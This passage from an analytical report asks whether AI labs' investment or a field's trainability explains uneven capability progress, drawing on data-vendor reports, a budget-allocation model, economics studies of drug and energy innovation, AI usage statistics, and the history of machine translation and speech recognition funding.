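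No published figures show how labs divide their purchases between coding, mathematics, law and other fields. Labs have good reason to hide this, because competitors would learn from a lab's purchases what it is trying to improve. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, once one of the largest data sellers, several labs largely stopped buying from Scale. SemiAnalysis says these labs didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most. Barber and Denain list secrecy as one reason labs make some environments themselves.

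SemiAnalysis made the clearest statement about what labs buy when it judged, in January 2026, that coding was in the most demand. It believed that buyers were even acquiring failed start-ups to turn their private code into environments. It also reported that Anthropic was expanding into computer use and biology, and that Google's teams mainly wanted environments for computer use and coding, especially machine learning. It gave no amounts for any of these fields.

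Sellers' statements suggest a move towards professional work. In June 2025 Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that labs increasingly wanted doctors, lawyers and bankers instead of academics, according to TBPN Digest's *Mercor CEO Brendan Foody* (2025). By November 2026 he was aiming at every profession, writing in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet tested models. He was announcing $750 million of new investment at the time, and he was describing the occupations Mercor would like to serve rather than what labs have bought.

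Contractor numbers are also hard to interpret. Foody describes a network of more than five million experts, but *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) reports that Mercor had only a little over 30,000 active contractors a week in May 2026. It was paying them over $14 million a week, or about $470 each, which is about five hours' work at the average rate of $90 an hour that Mercor later advertised. A count of contractors by profession could therefore be badly misleading, since a lawyer who marked one answer would count as much as a programmer who worked all week. Job advertisements don't show the mix of professions either, because Mercor says it has created 749,000 roles but doesn't break them down by profession.

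Pay by profession doesn't measure how much work labs buy from each profession. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, used records of more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, another company that supplies experts, and found that work paid more when it required a lot of judgement and was hard to reduce to rules. A high rate for surgeons would show that surgeons are scarce and that someone wants their help, but a lab might need only ten of them.

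Purchases probably also understate how much labs invest in coding. Labs already employ programmers, and software can turn public code into training tasks. SemiAnalysis describes a project called SWE-rebench, which began with about 450,000 proposed changes to public programs. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before it and all the failing tests passed afterwards, without breaking anything else. This produced 21,336 tasks without an expert having to write each one. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost about $5 million to $49 million. A lab that wanted as many legal tasks would probably have to pay lawyers to write most of them.

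### "Valuable" and "quantifiable"

The founder who expected business workflows to grow rapidly told Barber and Denain that labs care a great deal about "what's valuable and what is quantifiable". Expense reports meet both conditions. Companies process huge numbers of them, and a program can check whether the model entered the right amount under the right heading. Wing VC similarly says that coding and computer use were the first big markets for environments because they combined high economic value with detailed records of what the model did and fairly clean ways to check the result.

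"Valuable" roughly corresponds to demand, although a lab may also value a capability for its own research. Being "quantifiable" is only part of what makes work trainable. A biology experiment can produce a precise measurement, but SemiAnalysis points out that it may take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, whereas a model can try a coding task 64 times for very little. Labs can also make work more quantifiable, for example by buying rubrics.

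If labs look for both demand and trainability, their spending alone doesn't show how much each one matters. A lab might spend six times as much on coding tasks as on legal ones because programmers are better customers, or because coding responds better to training.

A lab may spend more on a field because models are hard to train in it. If mathematics problems cost $20 each and legal tasks cost $2,000 each, a lab can buy 10,000 problems or 100 tasks for $200,000. If lawyers must also check the rubrics and correct the grader's mistakes, the lab could spend a growing share of its budget on law while the model improves slowly. So a large share for one field could mean that customers want it badly, that training works well there, or that training works poorly and the lab has decided to pay for it anyway.

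Fields with only one of the two qualities are better evidence of whether labs follow demand. Mathematics is easy to score but has few paying customers, so a fall in purchases would suggest that they do. It could also mean that the available problems had become too easy for the models. Interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time, and one said a lab might discard a task once the rate reaches about 70 per cent.

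Many customers want photography, music and design, but there is no simple test for whether the work is good. SemiAnalysis reported that labs' spending on training in all three had picked up by January 2026. This is some evidence that labs will pay for training in hard-to-score work when they expect people to use it. But SemiAnalysis gives no amounts, and it says labs also wanted more variety in their training, so they may have bought these tasks partly to improve their models at other things.

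## How can the effect of investment be separated from the effect of trainability?

Labs invest more in capabilities they expect training to improve, so a correlation between investment and progress can't show how much of the progress the investment caused. A simple model shows how misleading this correlation can be.

### A lab that divides its budget

Suppose progress in a field equals its trainability multiplied by the square root of the investment in it. Each extra dollar therefore adds less progress than the one before, and doubling progress takes four times the money. A lab has 100 units of money to divide between code, with a trainability of 2, and law, with a trainability of 1. Progress is worth the same in both fields, and the lab wants to maximize total value.

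The lab will move money from one field to the other until the last unit spent adds equal value in both. That unit adds value × trainability ÷ (2 × √investment), which is equal across the fields when each budget is proportional to (value × trainability)². These squares are 4 for code and 1 for law, so the lab spends 80 on code and 20 on law.

| | Budget for code and law | Progress in code | Progress in law | Ratio |
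|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab has to split its budget equally | 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 2 to 1 |
| Lab chooses, equal value | 80 and 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 | 4 to 1 |
| Lab chooses, law worth twice as much | 50 and 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 2 to 1 |

With an equal split of the lab's money, code advances twice as far as law. The lab chooses to spend more on code, which raises the ratio to four. Counted in doublings, half of the gap therefore comes from investment. But the lab spends more on code only because code is more trainable. If law were just as trainable, the lab would split its money equally and there would be no gap. Investment can therefore reasonably be said to explain half of the gap or none of it, depending on whether one imagines changing the budgets or the fields' trainability.

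The estimate that investment accounts for half the gap also assumes that progress grows with the square root of investment. If progress grew with investment to the power of 0.2, so that returns fell much faster, investment would account for only a fifth of the gap.

Quadrupling either field's budget would only double its progress. Someone who saw only the budgets and the results would overestimate the effect of investment, because code got four times as much money as the other field and made four times as much progress.

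Suppose progress in law becomes worth twice as much. The lab now splits its money equally, so law's budget rises from 20 to 50. Progress in law rises by 58 per cent, because the square root of 2.5 is about 1.58. Law is no easier to train on than before, so this increase measures the true effect of investment. Economists have looked for real events like this in other industries.

### How ageing changed the market for drugs

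Economists use the term directed technical change for the idea that profit influences which technologies firms develop, as well as how much they invent overall. Tests of this idea have to account for reverse causality, because better products attract more buyers. For example, a large market for heart drugs may have encouraged companies to invent them, or good heart drugs may have created the market.

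In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) separated the two effects by using the ageing of the American population. For example, people under 30 use antibiotics most, while people in their fifties are the main users of oestrogens. As the baby boomers aged, the market for oestrogens grew relative to the market for antibiotics, regardless of which drugs were scientifically easier to improve.

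They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and used a survey from 1996 to 1998 to estimate what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They kept these shares fixed and multiplied them by the age groups' total incomes in each five-year period from 1970 to 2000. A successful new drug can't inflate this measure of "potential" market size, because it changes only when the age groups' sizes or incomes change. They then compared it with the number of drugs approved by the FDA, the American regulator. By comparing each category with itself over time, they removed any permanent differences between categories in how difficult the research was.

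When a category's potential market grew by 1 per cent, approvals of new non-generic drugs rose by about 3.8 per cent, with a standard error of 1.15. Approvals of drugs with a new active ingredient rose by about 3.5 per cent. Acemoglu and Linn considered these surprisingly large effects consistent with a proportional effect, in which a market twice the size attracts twice as many new drugs, because actual use of drugs also grew by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in the potential market.

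The introduction of drugs with new active ingredients seemed to track market size five years later more closely than current market size, although the estimate was imprecise. Companies can see that a population is ageing, so some of them probably started developing drugs before the market grew.

The result is somewhat fragile. Acemoglu and Linn gave more weight to categories with higher spending because the survey measured small categories poorly. When they weighted all categories equally, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell to 1.8, with a standard error of 1.6, so the true effect could be zero. They also couldn't rule out zero when they left out antibiotics. Nor can the design rule out a scientific advance that happened to help drugs for the middle-aged just as the baby boomers reached middle age. But controlling for public research funding and earlier trends in approvals made little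 difference to the result.

The main criticism concerns the size of the effect. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) used sales in fourteen countries rather than just the United States, and isolated changes in demand using national income and deaths from each group of diseases. They found that a 10 per cent larger market brought only 2.3 per cent more new drugs, and noted that Acemoglu and Linn's estimate was far above the rest of the literature. Acemoglu and Linn's estimate of nearly 4 refers to potential market size. For actual market size, their estimate is roughly 1, which is still about four times the 0.23 found by Dubois and colleagues. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the effect is small because a growing market attracts competitors, who reduce profits, or because companies use up the best ideas first.

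Neither study directly measured scientific opportunity in each field. Rake (2012), in *Determinants of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, tried to measure it by the growth in scientific publications relevant to each medical condition. He found that larger markets and greater scientific opportunity were both associated with more new drugs.

### How energy prices changed what people invented

Energy prices jumped in the 1970s, which made energy-saving inventions more valuable but no easier to come up with. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 and found that energy prices and the quality of existing knowledge both had strong positive effects on energy-saving invention.

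In a draft of the same article, Popp (1999) sorted patents into 22 groups, such as solar energy and the reuse of industrial waste heat. He measured each group's share of all successful patent applications by Americans, so that a general rise or fall in patenting wouldn't distort the results. He measured technological opportunity using the earlier patents that each patent has to cite. If inventors cited the solar patents of 1975 unusually often, those patents probably gave them something useful to build on, and solar research should have been more productive the following year.

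In the draft, a 10 per cent rise in energy prices increased energy technologies' share of patents by about 6 per cent, mostly after a year. But opportunity had a larger effect. In an average year, changes in the usefulness of earlier patents moved patenting by 6.8 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent for changes in price.

Patenting in most of the groups peaked in the late 1970s, even though energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributed this partly to diminishing returns, as inventors used up the most promising ideas. When he didn't account for diminishing returns, the estimated effect of prices shrank, because falling returns had hidden part of it. Similarly, if AI labs spent heavily on improving their models' accounting skills and progress slowed after two good years, it would be wrong to infer that the money had never made a difference.

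The main weakness is that energy prices rose for everyone at about the same time, so anything else that changed in those years, such as public concern about energy, could have encouraged the same inventions. Popp accounted for federal research spending but could not account for every other influence. The draft also suggests that some of the first patents after the crisis were existing ideas that inventors took "off the shelf" once they became profitable. Popp (2003) also notes in *Lessons From Patents* that some patents are extremely valuable and others almost worthless.

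Ley, Stucki and Woerter partly addressed the problem of timing by using separate energy prices for each industry in 18 countries over 30 years. When average prices over the previous five years were 10 per cent higher, the ratio of green to other inventions was 4.8 per cent higher. This is close to Popp's 6 per cent, though the two studies measured slightly different things.

### Economic models of AI progress

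Economists have built several models of AI progress since 2025, but these mostly address other questions. *GATE* (2025) links investment in AI to economic growth and models how incentives affect the allocation of computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closer. It models a developer that divides researchers and computing power among the tasks of AI research to maximize research output, but the developer doesn't choose between capabilities such as code and law. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists directed technical change among the features that future work should add.

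Koren, Bárány and Wohak (2026), in *The Directions of Technical Change*, model which kinds of work people adopt AI for. In their model, a worker uses a tool if it saves more time than it takes to supervise, so a small improvement can cause a large jump in use when many workers are close to that point. This is a good reason to be careful with revenue figures. Sales of legal AI might triple after a minor technical improvement, but that would be little evidence about whether sales cause improvement.

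Demand and trainability may also share a cause, which would make them harder to separate. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), work done by AI agents counts only to the extent that someone can verify it. If so, customers should pay more for work they can check, and easy checking is also much of what makes a field trainable. In the example above, suppose that progress in code is worth twice as much as progress in law because buyers can test programs. The lab would split its money about 94 to 6 between code and law, and code would advance eight times as far. Most people would probably attribute part of this gap to demand, since customers really would value code more, but the whole gap would come from how easy code is to check.

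### Events that change demand

The best test would use an event that changes only demand. For example, in 1991 American health officials recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, which suddenly enlarged its market. According to Acemoglu and Linn, Amy Finkelstein found that companies started significantly more clinical trials after this and two other policies that made vaccines more profitable.

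Suppose a government required every large company to file an annual report on its water use. If demand drives AI progress, labs should buy training tasks for these reports, and models should improve faster at writing them than at writing similar reports that no law requires. If labs bought the tasks but models improved no faster, trainability would be the more likely obstacle.

Both steps need to be checked because investment may respond to demand much more strongly than results do. A study described by Dubois and colleagues found that Medicare Part D, which subsidised drugs for elderly and disabled Americans, led to 2.8 per cent more early clinical trials for each 1 per cent of growth in the market. But the additional trials may have been less likely than others to produce a useful drug. Similarly, AI labs could buy more training tasks without their models improving much.

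Real events rarely separate the two effects so cleanly. The government would probably publish a standard form for the report, which would make the work easier to grade as well as more valuable. Politicians may also require or subsidise something because the technology is nearly ready, a problem that Dubois and colleagues raise about drugs. And labs that expect a law may start training before it passes, so a comparison starting when the law takes effect would miss part of their response.

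### Comparing labs

Comparing labs with different customers is another way to separate the two effects. In the model, a lab that values code and law equally makes four times as much progress in code as in law, while a lab that values law twice as much as code makes only twice as much progress in code as in law. If each field is as trainable for one lab as for the other, only the labs' priorities can explain the difference between these ratios. The comparison also works if one lab is better at everything, because it measures each lab's progress in code against its own progress in law.

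The effects of investment and trainability are hard to separate because labs may specialise in what they already do well. A lab with an excellent grader for legal work can train on law more easily than its competitors can, and it may look for law firms as customers for that reason. Chance also affects how well models perform. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress by the leading models to more computing power, but also finds significant differences between models from the same developer. Specialisation could explain these differences, but so could experiments and the unpredictability of training. Comparing one model from each lab would therefore do little to separate the two effects.

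### Measuring progress per dollar

Dividing each field's progress by the money spent on it shows the true difference in trainability only when the budgets are equal. When the lab in the model chooses its own budgets and values both fields equally, this calculation gives 17.9/80 for code and 4.5/20 for law, or about 0.22 in both cases. Code is twice as trainable, but a dollar seems to buy the same progress in each field because the lab has already used up more of the easy gains in code.

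To separate the two effects, researchers could take several copies of an open model, train each on code, law or accounting with a randomly chosen budget, and measure the improvement. Because the budgets would be random, a field's trainability couldn't influence how much was spent on it. The results would show how trainable each field is and how quickly returns fall as spending grows, which is enough to estimate what an equal split of investment would have achieved.

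This experiment is probably the most useful test that people outside the labs could run, but it has limits. Small models may respond differently from the leading ones, and poorly designed legal tasks would make law look less trainable than it is. The open model would also have already learned from large amounts of public code, so the experiment would measure how trainable the fields are now, not when labs first chose to concentrate on code. Researchers would also need a common scale for measuring progress across fields.

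Labs could get better evidence from their own records. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026), a theoretical paper, attributes uneven capabilities to the way developers divide training effort. It proposes measuring this division in real training runs to see whether the early division predicts later unevenness better than the scale of training does. But a successful prediction wouldn't separate the effect of investment from that of trainability. If a lab directs its early effort to the fields that respond best to training, early effort will predict later strengths even if trainability is the real cause. To separate the two effects, the lab would have to vary some of its effort at random.

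### Fields that improve without money, or stall despite it

If models improved at legal work while labs spent nothing on it, investment in law couldn't be the reason. The improvement might be spillover from training on code. Researchers can test for this by training an open model only on code and then giving it legal questions.

With commercial models, it is hard to know that a lab spent nothing on a capability. A lab that has never mentioned legal training may still have bought thousands of legal tasks. Spillover also complicates the other tests. If spending on code also improves legal work, labs with very different priorities could end up with similar models, and someone comparing them might wrongly conclude that investment doesn't matter.

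Fields that stall despite heavy investment are evidence that trainability matters, but they should be rare if labs choose sensibly. In the model, a field with a tenth of code's trainability gets as much money as code only if progress there is worth ten times as much. But labs don't know a field's trainability in advance. If a lab wrongly expects robots to be as easy to train as coding models and spends accordingly, its results help separate the effect of trainability from that of investment.

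A field can stall despite investment even if it is trainable, because the lab may have bought poor training tasks or may be a year away from a breakthrough. Mathematics is a useful contrasting case because few customers pay for it, so commercial demand is less likely to explain progress there.

### Predicting before the results are known

Investment and trainability can each seem to explain almost any pattern afterwards. If models become good at tax returns, one person can point to the size of the market and another can point out that software can check the arithmetic. Registering predictions in advance makes it harder to fit an explanation to the result.

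For example, forecasters could agree in January on two kinds of insurance work that seem equally easy to grade, when a new regulation is about to make only one of them much more valuable. Those who favour the investment explanation might predict that, within eighteen months, models' success rate on unpublished tasks would rise at least five percentage points more for that kind of work than for the other. Those who favour the trainability explanation would predict a much smaller difference. The two sides need to predict different results, since a forecast that coding will keep improving would fit both explanations.

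The weak point is that labs keep their spending secret, so if no difference appeared, supporters of the investment explanation could say that the labs had never spent the money. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* recommends surveys and field experiments inside the labs to improve estimates of its model's key parameters, and the same access would help here. Before training begins, a lab could give its budget for each field to an independent auditor, who could publish the figures with the results.

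## Is AI used most for coding because it is good at it, or good at it because it is used?

Programmers may use AI heavily because it writes good code, or their heavy use may have led labs to improve its coding. Usage data are the most detailed public record of what people ask AI to do, but a large share for coding would fit either explanation. Knowing whether use or ability grew first would be more informative.

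### How much AI use is coding?

Estimates range from about 4 per cent to more than half, depending on the product and on what researchers count.

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude. For the September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) had Claude match a million conversations to tasks in O\*NET, so that no person had to read them, and then grouped the tasks by occupation. Correcting errors in software, for example, counts as computer and mathematical work, a category that consists mostly of coding. The table gives that category's share of conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer website, and of requests through the API, which mostly come from businesses and developers.

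| Month | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 37.2% | Not reported |
| March 2025 | 39.6% | Not reported |
| August 2025 | 36.9% | 44% |
| November 2025 | 34% | 46% |
| February 2026 | 35% | Higher than in August |

The November figures come from the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026). In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) explained that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code's traffic appears. So the lower share on Claude.ai doesn't mean that people were coding less with Claude. The API share is also hard to interpret, because Claude Code splits one job into many small requests and the index counts each as a task. Anthropic also reported in the March edition that computing's share of Claude.ai had fallen by 18 per cent since August, which would make it about 30 per cent, not 35.

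The June 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026) put computing at roughly 30 per cent of Claude use. It also found that only about a sixth of chat and Cowork conversations produced code or other technical work. Someone who asks why a program crashes may get an explanation instead of code, which could account for some of the difference.

Programming is a much smaller part of ChatGPT use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used a language model to classify one message from each. Programming accounted for 4.2 per cent of these messages. By the end of the period, practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, made up about 29 per cent, while writing and seeking information each made up 24 per cent. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI. The study covered only the Free, Plus and Pro plans,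 so it left out companies' accounts and the API.

The highest figure for coding's share of AI use comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that programming grew from about 11 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half late that year. These shares are based on about 0.25 per cent of prompts, which Google's text classifier labelled using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. Consistent labels only became available in May 2025, so the 11 per cent figure for early 2025 is doubtful.

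### Messages, tokens and money

The products have different customers. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by the end of July 2025, and many of them wanted help with homework or cooking. OpenRouter attracts developers who build software on models. Customers' jobs also affect Claude use. Anthropic found in the January edition that the share of workers in computing jobs accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use per person among US states.

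Chatterji and colleagues also note that an earlier study of Claude, unlike theirs, counted only conversations that might be related to work. This explains little of the gap, because technical help, which covers programming, calculation and data analysis, made up about 5 per cent of all ChatGPT messages in mid-2025 and only about 10 per cent of those related to work.

Counting tokens instead of messages makes a bigger difference, because a coding tool may send the model several long files along with a one-line request. On OpenRouter, programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 requests are for code, and that these are four times as long as the others and go to a model that costs three times as much per token. Code would then account for half the tokens and three quarters of the spending.

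| | Coding | Everything else | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Tokens per request | 20,000 | 5,000 | |
| Total tokens | 400,000 | 400,000 | 50% |
| Price per million tokens | $3 | $1 | |
| Spending | $1.20 | $0.40 | 75% |

Coding makes up a fifth, half or three-quarters of the same AI use, depending on the unit of measurement. A difference in price between coding and other uses is plausible, since in February 2026 paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, Anthropic's more expensive class of model, for 55 per cent of computing tasks and 45 per cent of educational ones.

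A rising share of tokens can also exaggerate the growth in use. If the coding requests in the example had once been as short as the others, coding's share would have risen from 20 to 50 per cent of tokens as its requests grew longer, without anyone making an additional request. Some of the growth in coding's share on OpenRouter probably happened this way, as programmers moved from asking questions to using agents.

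With agents, the amount of use also depends less on the number of users. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

### Which came first in coding?

If use makes models better, better models should follow heavy use by some months, once labs have learned from it. The labs with the most coding users should also improve the most. If ability attracts users, use should rise soon after a better model comes out, and customers should move to the lab that made it.

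| Date | New models and tools | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | OpenAI trains Codex, a model for writing code, on public programs | GitHub offers a preview of Copilot, which runs on Codex |
| June 2022 | | GitHub puts Copilot on general sale |
| June 2024 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Coding sales take off with this model, according to Menlo Ventures |
| February to May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Code, and OpenAI releases a coding agent also called Codex | Claude Code reaches a $1 billion run rate within six months |
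| Late 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | Programming exceeds half of OpenRouter's tokens |

The first jump in coding ability can't have come from people using AI to code, because hardly anyone did so before Codex. Before Copilot had any users, OpenAI trained Codex on programs that people had written for their own purposes and shared publicly.

In 2024 OpenAI had far more users than Anthropic, and its models also powered Copilot, but Menlo credits an Anthropic model with the commercial breakthrough. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that more use simply leads to a better coding model, although OpenAI may not have been allowed to train on what Copilot's users wrote.

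In 2025, use of AI for coding grew after new products as well as new models were released. Boris Cherny built Claude Code on a model that Anthropic already had, so some of the later growth probably came from making an existing ability easier to use.

Other kinds of work are sometimes easier to interpret, because a lab added a new ability on a known date. Anthropic gave Claude web search in March 2025, and Appel and colleagues found that searching databases and similar sources rose from 0.03 to 0.49 per cent of Claude.ai conversations by August. ChatGPT gained better image generation that spring, and multimedia messages spiked in April before settling at a higher level than before the spike. On OpenRouter, use of open models (those anyone can download) jumped when DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out, and much of the increase lasted.

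In all these cases, use rose after the ability arrived, usually within weeks or months. Use may still have helped improve the models later, since by 2026 labs had seen a great many agents succeed and fail at real programming and could have learned from them. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 per cent in October 2025 to 19 per cent in April 2026. Better models may have left users with fewer bugs, but these figures don't show whether earlier sessions made the models better.

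The timeline is evidence that use didn't start coding's lead, but expected revenue could have. Labs, like the drug companies that Acemoglu and Linn studied, can act on demand they expect.

### Why didn't writing and advice pull ahead?

ChatGPT is a good test of whether use alone drives progress, because its users rarely ask for code. In mid-2025 they sent nearly six times as many messages about writing as about programming, and about seven times as many asking for practical guidance. If use alone drove progress, OpenAI's models should have improved fastest at writing and practical guidance.

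Writing was the most common use in July 2024, at 36 per cent of messages, while mathematical calculation made up only about 3 per cent over the whole period. That September, OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, which Aubakirova and colleagues credit with better mathematical reasoning, logical consistency and multi-step decisions. Some of these improvements may have helped with writing, but a lab that simply followed its users would probably not have worked on them first.

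Writing's share fell to 24 per cent a year later, but total use grew so much that the number of writing messages still rose. Applying the shares to ChatGPT's totals for June of each year gives an increase from about 160 million to 630 million writing messages a day, and from about 54 million to 131 million for technical help. OpenAI therefore had more examples of people asking for writing than ever before, and nearly five times as many as for technical help.

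Roleplay is a similar case. On OpenRouter, it accounted for about 52 per cent of the tokens that open models handled, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for programming. Aubakirova and colleagues believe that developers have tailored some models to this demand. Even so, people seldom mention roleplay among the AI capabilities that have improved fastest.

### Does revenue matter more than the number of users?

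A lab may care more about one programmer who spends $200 a month than about a hundred people who ask for recipes on a free plan. This would explain why labs could put coding first despite its small share of ChatGPT messages. Menlo estimates that coding accounts for 44 per cent of business spending on AI deployment, which fits this explanation much better than a count of users does.

But revenue also depends on what models can already do. Suppose lawyers would pay $500 a month for an AI system that drafts contracts reliably, and programmers would pay $200 for one that codes reliably. If only the coding system works, a lab earns $200 from each programmer and nothing from lawyers. Someone looking at the lab's sales would conclude that demand was stronger among programmers.

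Appel and colleagues found some evidence that businesses choose tasks based more on what the model can do, and how much money automation would save or earn, than on what the tasks cost to run. The most common tasks that API customers gave Claude tended to cost more than the rarer ones, and customers were not very sensitive to price. High spending on coding is therefore partly a result of good coding models.

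Revenue also came late. Businesses still spent fairly little on coding tools in 2024, the year Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so a lab that improved its models' coding to make money before then must have been acting mainly on a forecast.

Labs also have less commercial reason to favour coding when they earn their revenue from subscriptions rather than the API. A customer on a flat monthly plan pays the same for recipes as for code, and coding may cost the lab more because it uses more tokens. This may not hold if programmers are more likely to subscribe or to choose the expensive plans.

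### Did writing improve without anyone measuring it?

AI may have become much better at writing without the gains being measured by scores like those from coding benchmarks. Some evidence for this comes from Mertens and colleagues, who had workers judge models' work on text-based tasks. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families.

Much everyday writing also leaves little room for improvement. About two-thirds of the writing messages to ChatGPT asked it to change text the user provided, such as by editing or translating it. If an early model could already turn a rough email into a good one, a much better model's version might look no different. Longer work, such as a biography or a report based on hundreds of documents, would be a better test.

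Blind comparisons could help show whether AI has improved less at writing than at coding. Researchers could give experienced editors two unlabeled drafts, one from a 2024 model and one from a 2026 model, and have programmers compare two programs in the same way. If editors preferred the newer draft about as often as programmers preferred the newer program, it would be hard to argue that writing had lagged far behind. The assignments in both fields would have to be difficult enough that the older model's work left room for improvement.

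However, if writing is hard for researchers to score, it is also hard for labs to train on, even with millions of users' reactions to learn from. So if writing fell behind for this reason, the cause was the difficulty of training. If it didn't fall behind, coding's lead is smaller than people think, and there is less of a gap for demand to explain.

### Reading usage shares correctly

Use can rise sharply without any change in ability. On 14 April 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions made up eight times as large a share of Claude conversations as on an average day in May. Two days later, that share had dropped sharply. The calendar also affects comparisons over several months. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because some students were on holiday.

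A small share of use isn't good evidence that AI is weak at a task either. Managers made up 23 per cent of respondents to Anthropic's survey in 2026, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions. Managers may find Claude poor at managing, as many respondents did, or they may just want its help with spreadsheets and presentations.

Usage shares show what a product's users want help with, which failures the lab is likely to hear about, and which users the lab would lose if it neglected a kind of work. If people keep paying to use a model for a task, the model is probably good enough at it to be worth the price. But usage shares don't measure how quickly the model improved, which requires giving old and new models the same tasks.

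Frequent data could still help separate cause from effect. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, so it could compare use just before and just after a new model comes out. If use rose only for the tasks the new model did better, ability would be the likely cause. Testing whether use improves ability would require an event that changes only demand.

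## Did funding and datasets steer machine learning before large language models?

Government agencies started, cut and redirected AI funding several times before large language models existed, and enough time has passed to see what followed. Researchers also used some data that had been produced for reasons unrelated to AI. Both facts make it easier to judge whether money and data steered progress or went where progress already looked likely.

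### The committee that cut off translation research

In the 1950s the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA began funding research on machine translation, mainly from Russian. In 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. In 1966 the committee reported that there was no useful machine translation and no immediate prospect of it. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years.

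In the chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, the committee put the cost at about $20 million over ten years, more than the government spent on translation in a year. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, because the committee's total included computer equipment, work abroad and research only loosely related to translation.

ALPAC based its argument partly on low demand for translation. The government had no vacant translator posts, and one federal service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. The committee said its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need. It also found that computers translated badly. Documents took 109 days when the US Foreign Technology Division used its own translation system, partly because people had to correct the output, compared with at least 65 days for outside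 contractors.

Hutchins objects that ALPAC considered only the needs of American scientists and government agencies, and ignored those of business. He also thinks it was unfair to compare general-purpose systems with a 1954 demonstration that only had to handle a small set of chosen sentences.

The cut probably slowed research, but lack of money wasn't the original obstacle. Millions of dollars had already produced little progress, and the best-known project, at Georgetown University, had received no funding since 1963. Some projects continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that ran until 1975 and was revived in 1978 with money from Siemens. Hutchins, in *Machine Translation*, dates the wider revival to the 1980s, when researchers tried new approaches.

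### Speech recognition and the shared test

Pierce criticised research on speech recognition too, and funding for both fields dried up. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits Charles Wayne of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that evaluation "was not a thing" when Church was a graduate student in the late 1970s.

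Researchers call Wayne's approach the common task method. Every team gets the same recordings to learn from, the organisers hold back others for the test, and a computer scores each program's transcripts. Suppose a speaker says "show me flights to Boston on Monday morning" and a program writes "show me flights to Austin Monday morning". The program got one of the eight words wrong and missed another, so its error rate is 25 per cent. A funder can use these scores to compare programs without understanding how they work.

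DARPA had previously trusted researchers more. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers recall "patient money" that came without required results, and small demonstrations that counted as successes if they astonished people. Some thought shared tests also became necessary because the field had grown too large for everyone to know everyone else.

Church argues that nobody could have funded any other kind of programme at the time, at least in America. If he is right, speech recognition got funding partly because a computer could score the results, much as Toner says labs favoured coding because a computer can grade the answers.

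DARPA's money mattered for speech data because researchers couldn't simply collect matched recordings and transcripts. DARPA funded the work that led to TIMIT, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as an influential speech benchmark. Triple Canopy's *how to own a pool and like it* describes a five-month recording project, paid for by DARPA, in which people read peculiar sentences, including one about a sailboat with "a bone in her teeth". Many of the sentences sounded stilted, a quality researchers called "lab speech".

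DARPA contributed less to the method itself. IBM researchers under Frederick Jelinek were already using statistics to recognise speech in the 1970s, and Bill Highleyman had outlined many of the principles of shared testing in a 1959 thesis on handwriting. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), DARPA had the authority and resources to make shared tests the norm. Their adoption helped move the field from symbolic AI, in which people write the rules, to machine learning. Computers also became much faster over the same period, so it is hard to know how much DARPA's programme improved speech recognition.

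### How translation came back

Translation researchers, unlike speech researchers, had a large supply of examples that somebody else had paid for. Canada's parliament publishes its debates in English and French, and in the late 1980s IBM researchers began using them to build a system that learned from matched sentences instead of linguists' rules. The system could estimate how likely "house" was to mean "maison" or "Chambre" from how often each word appeared in the matching French sentences.

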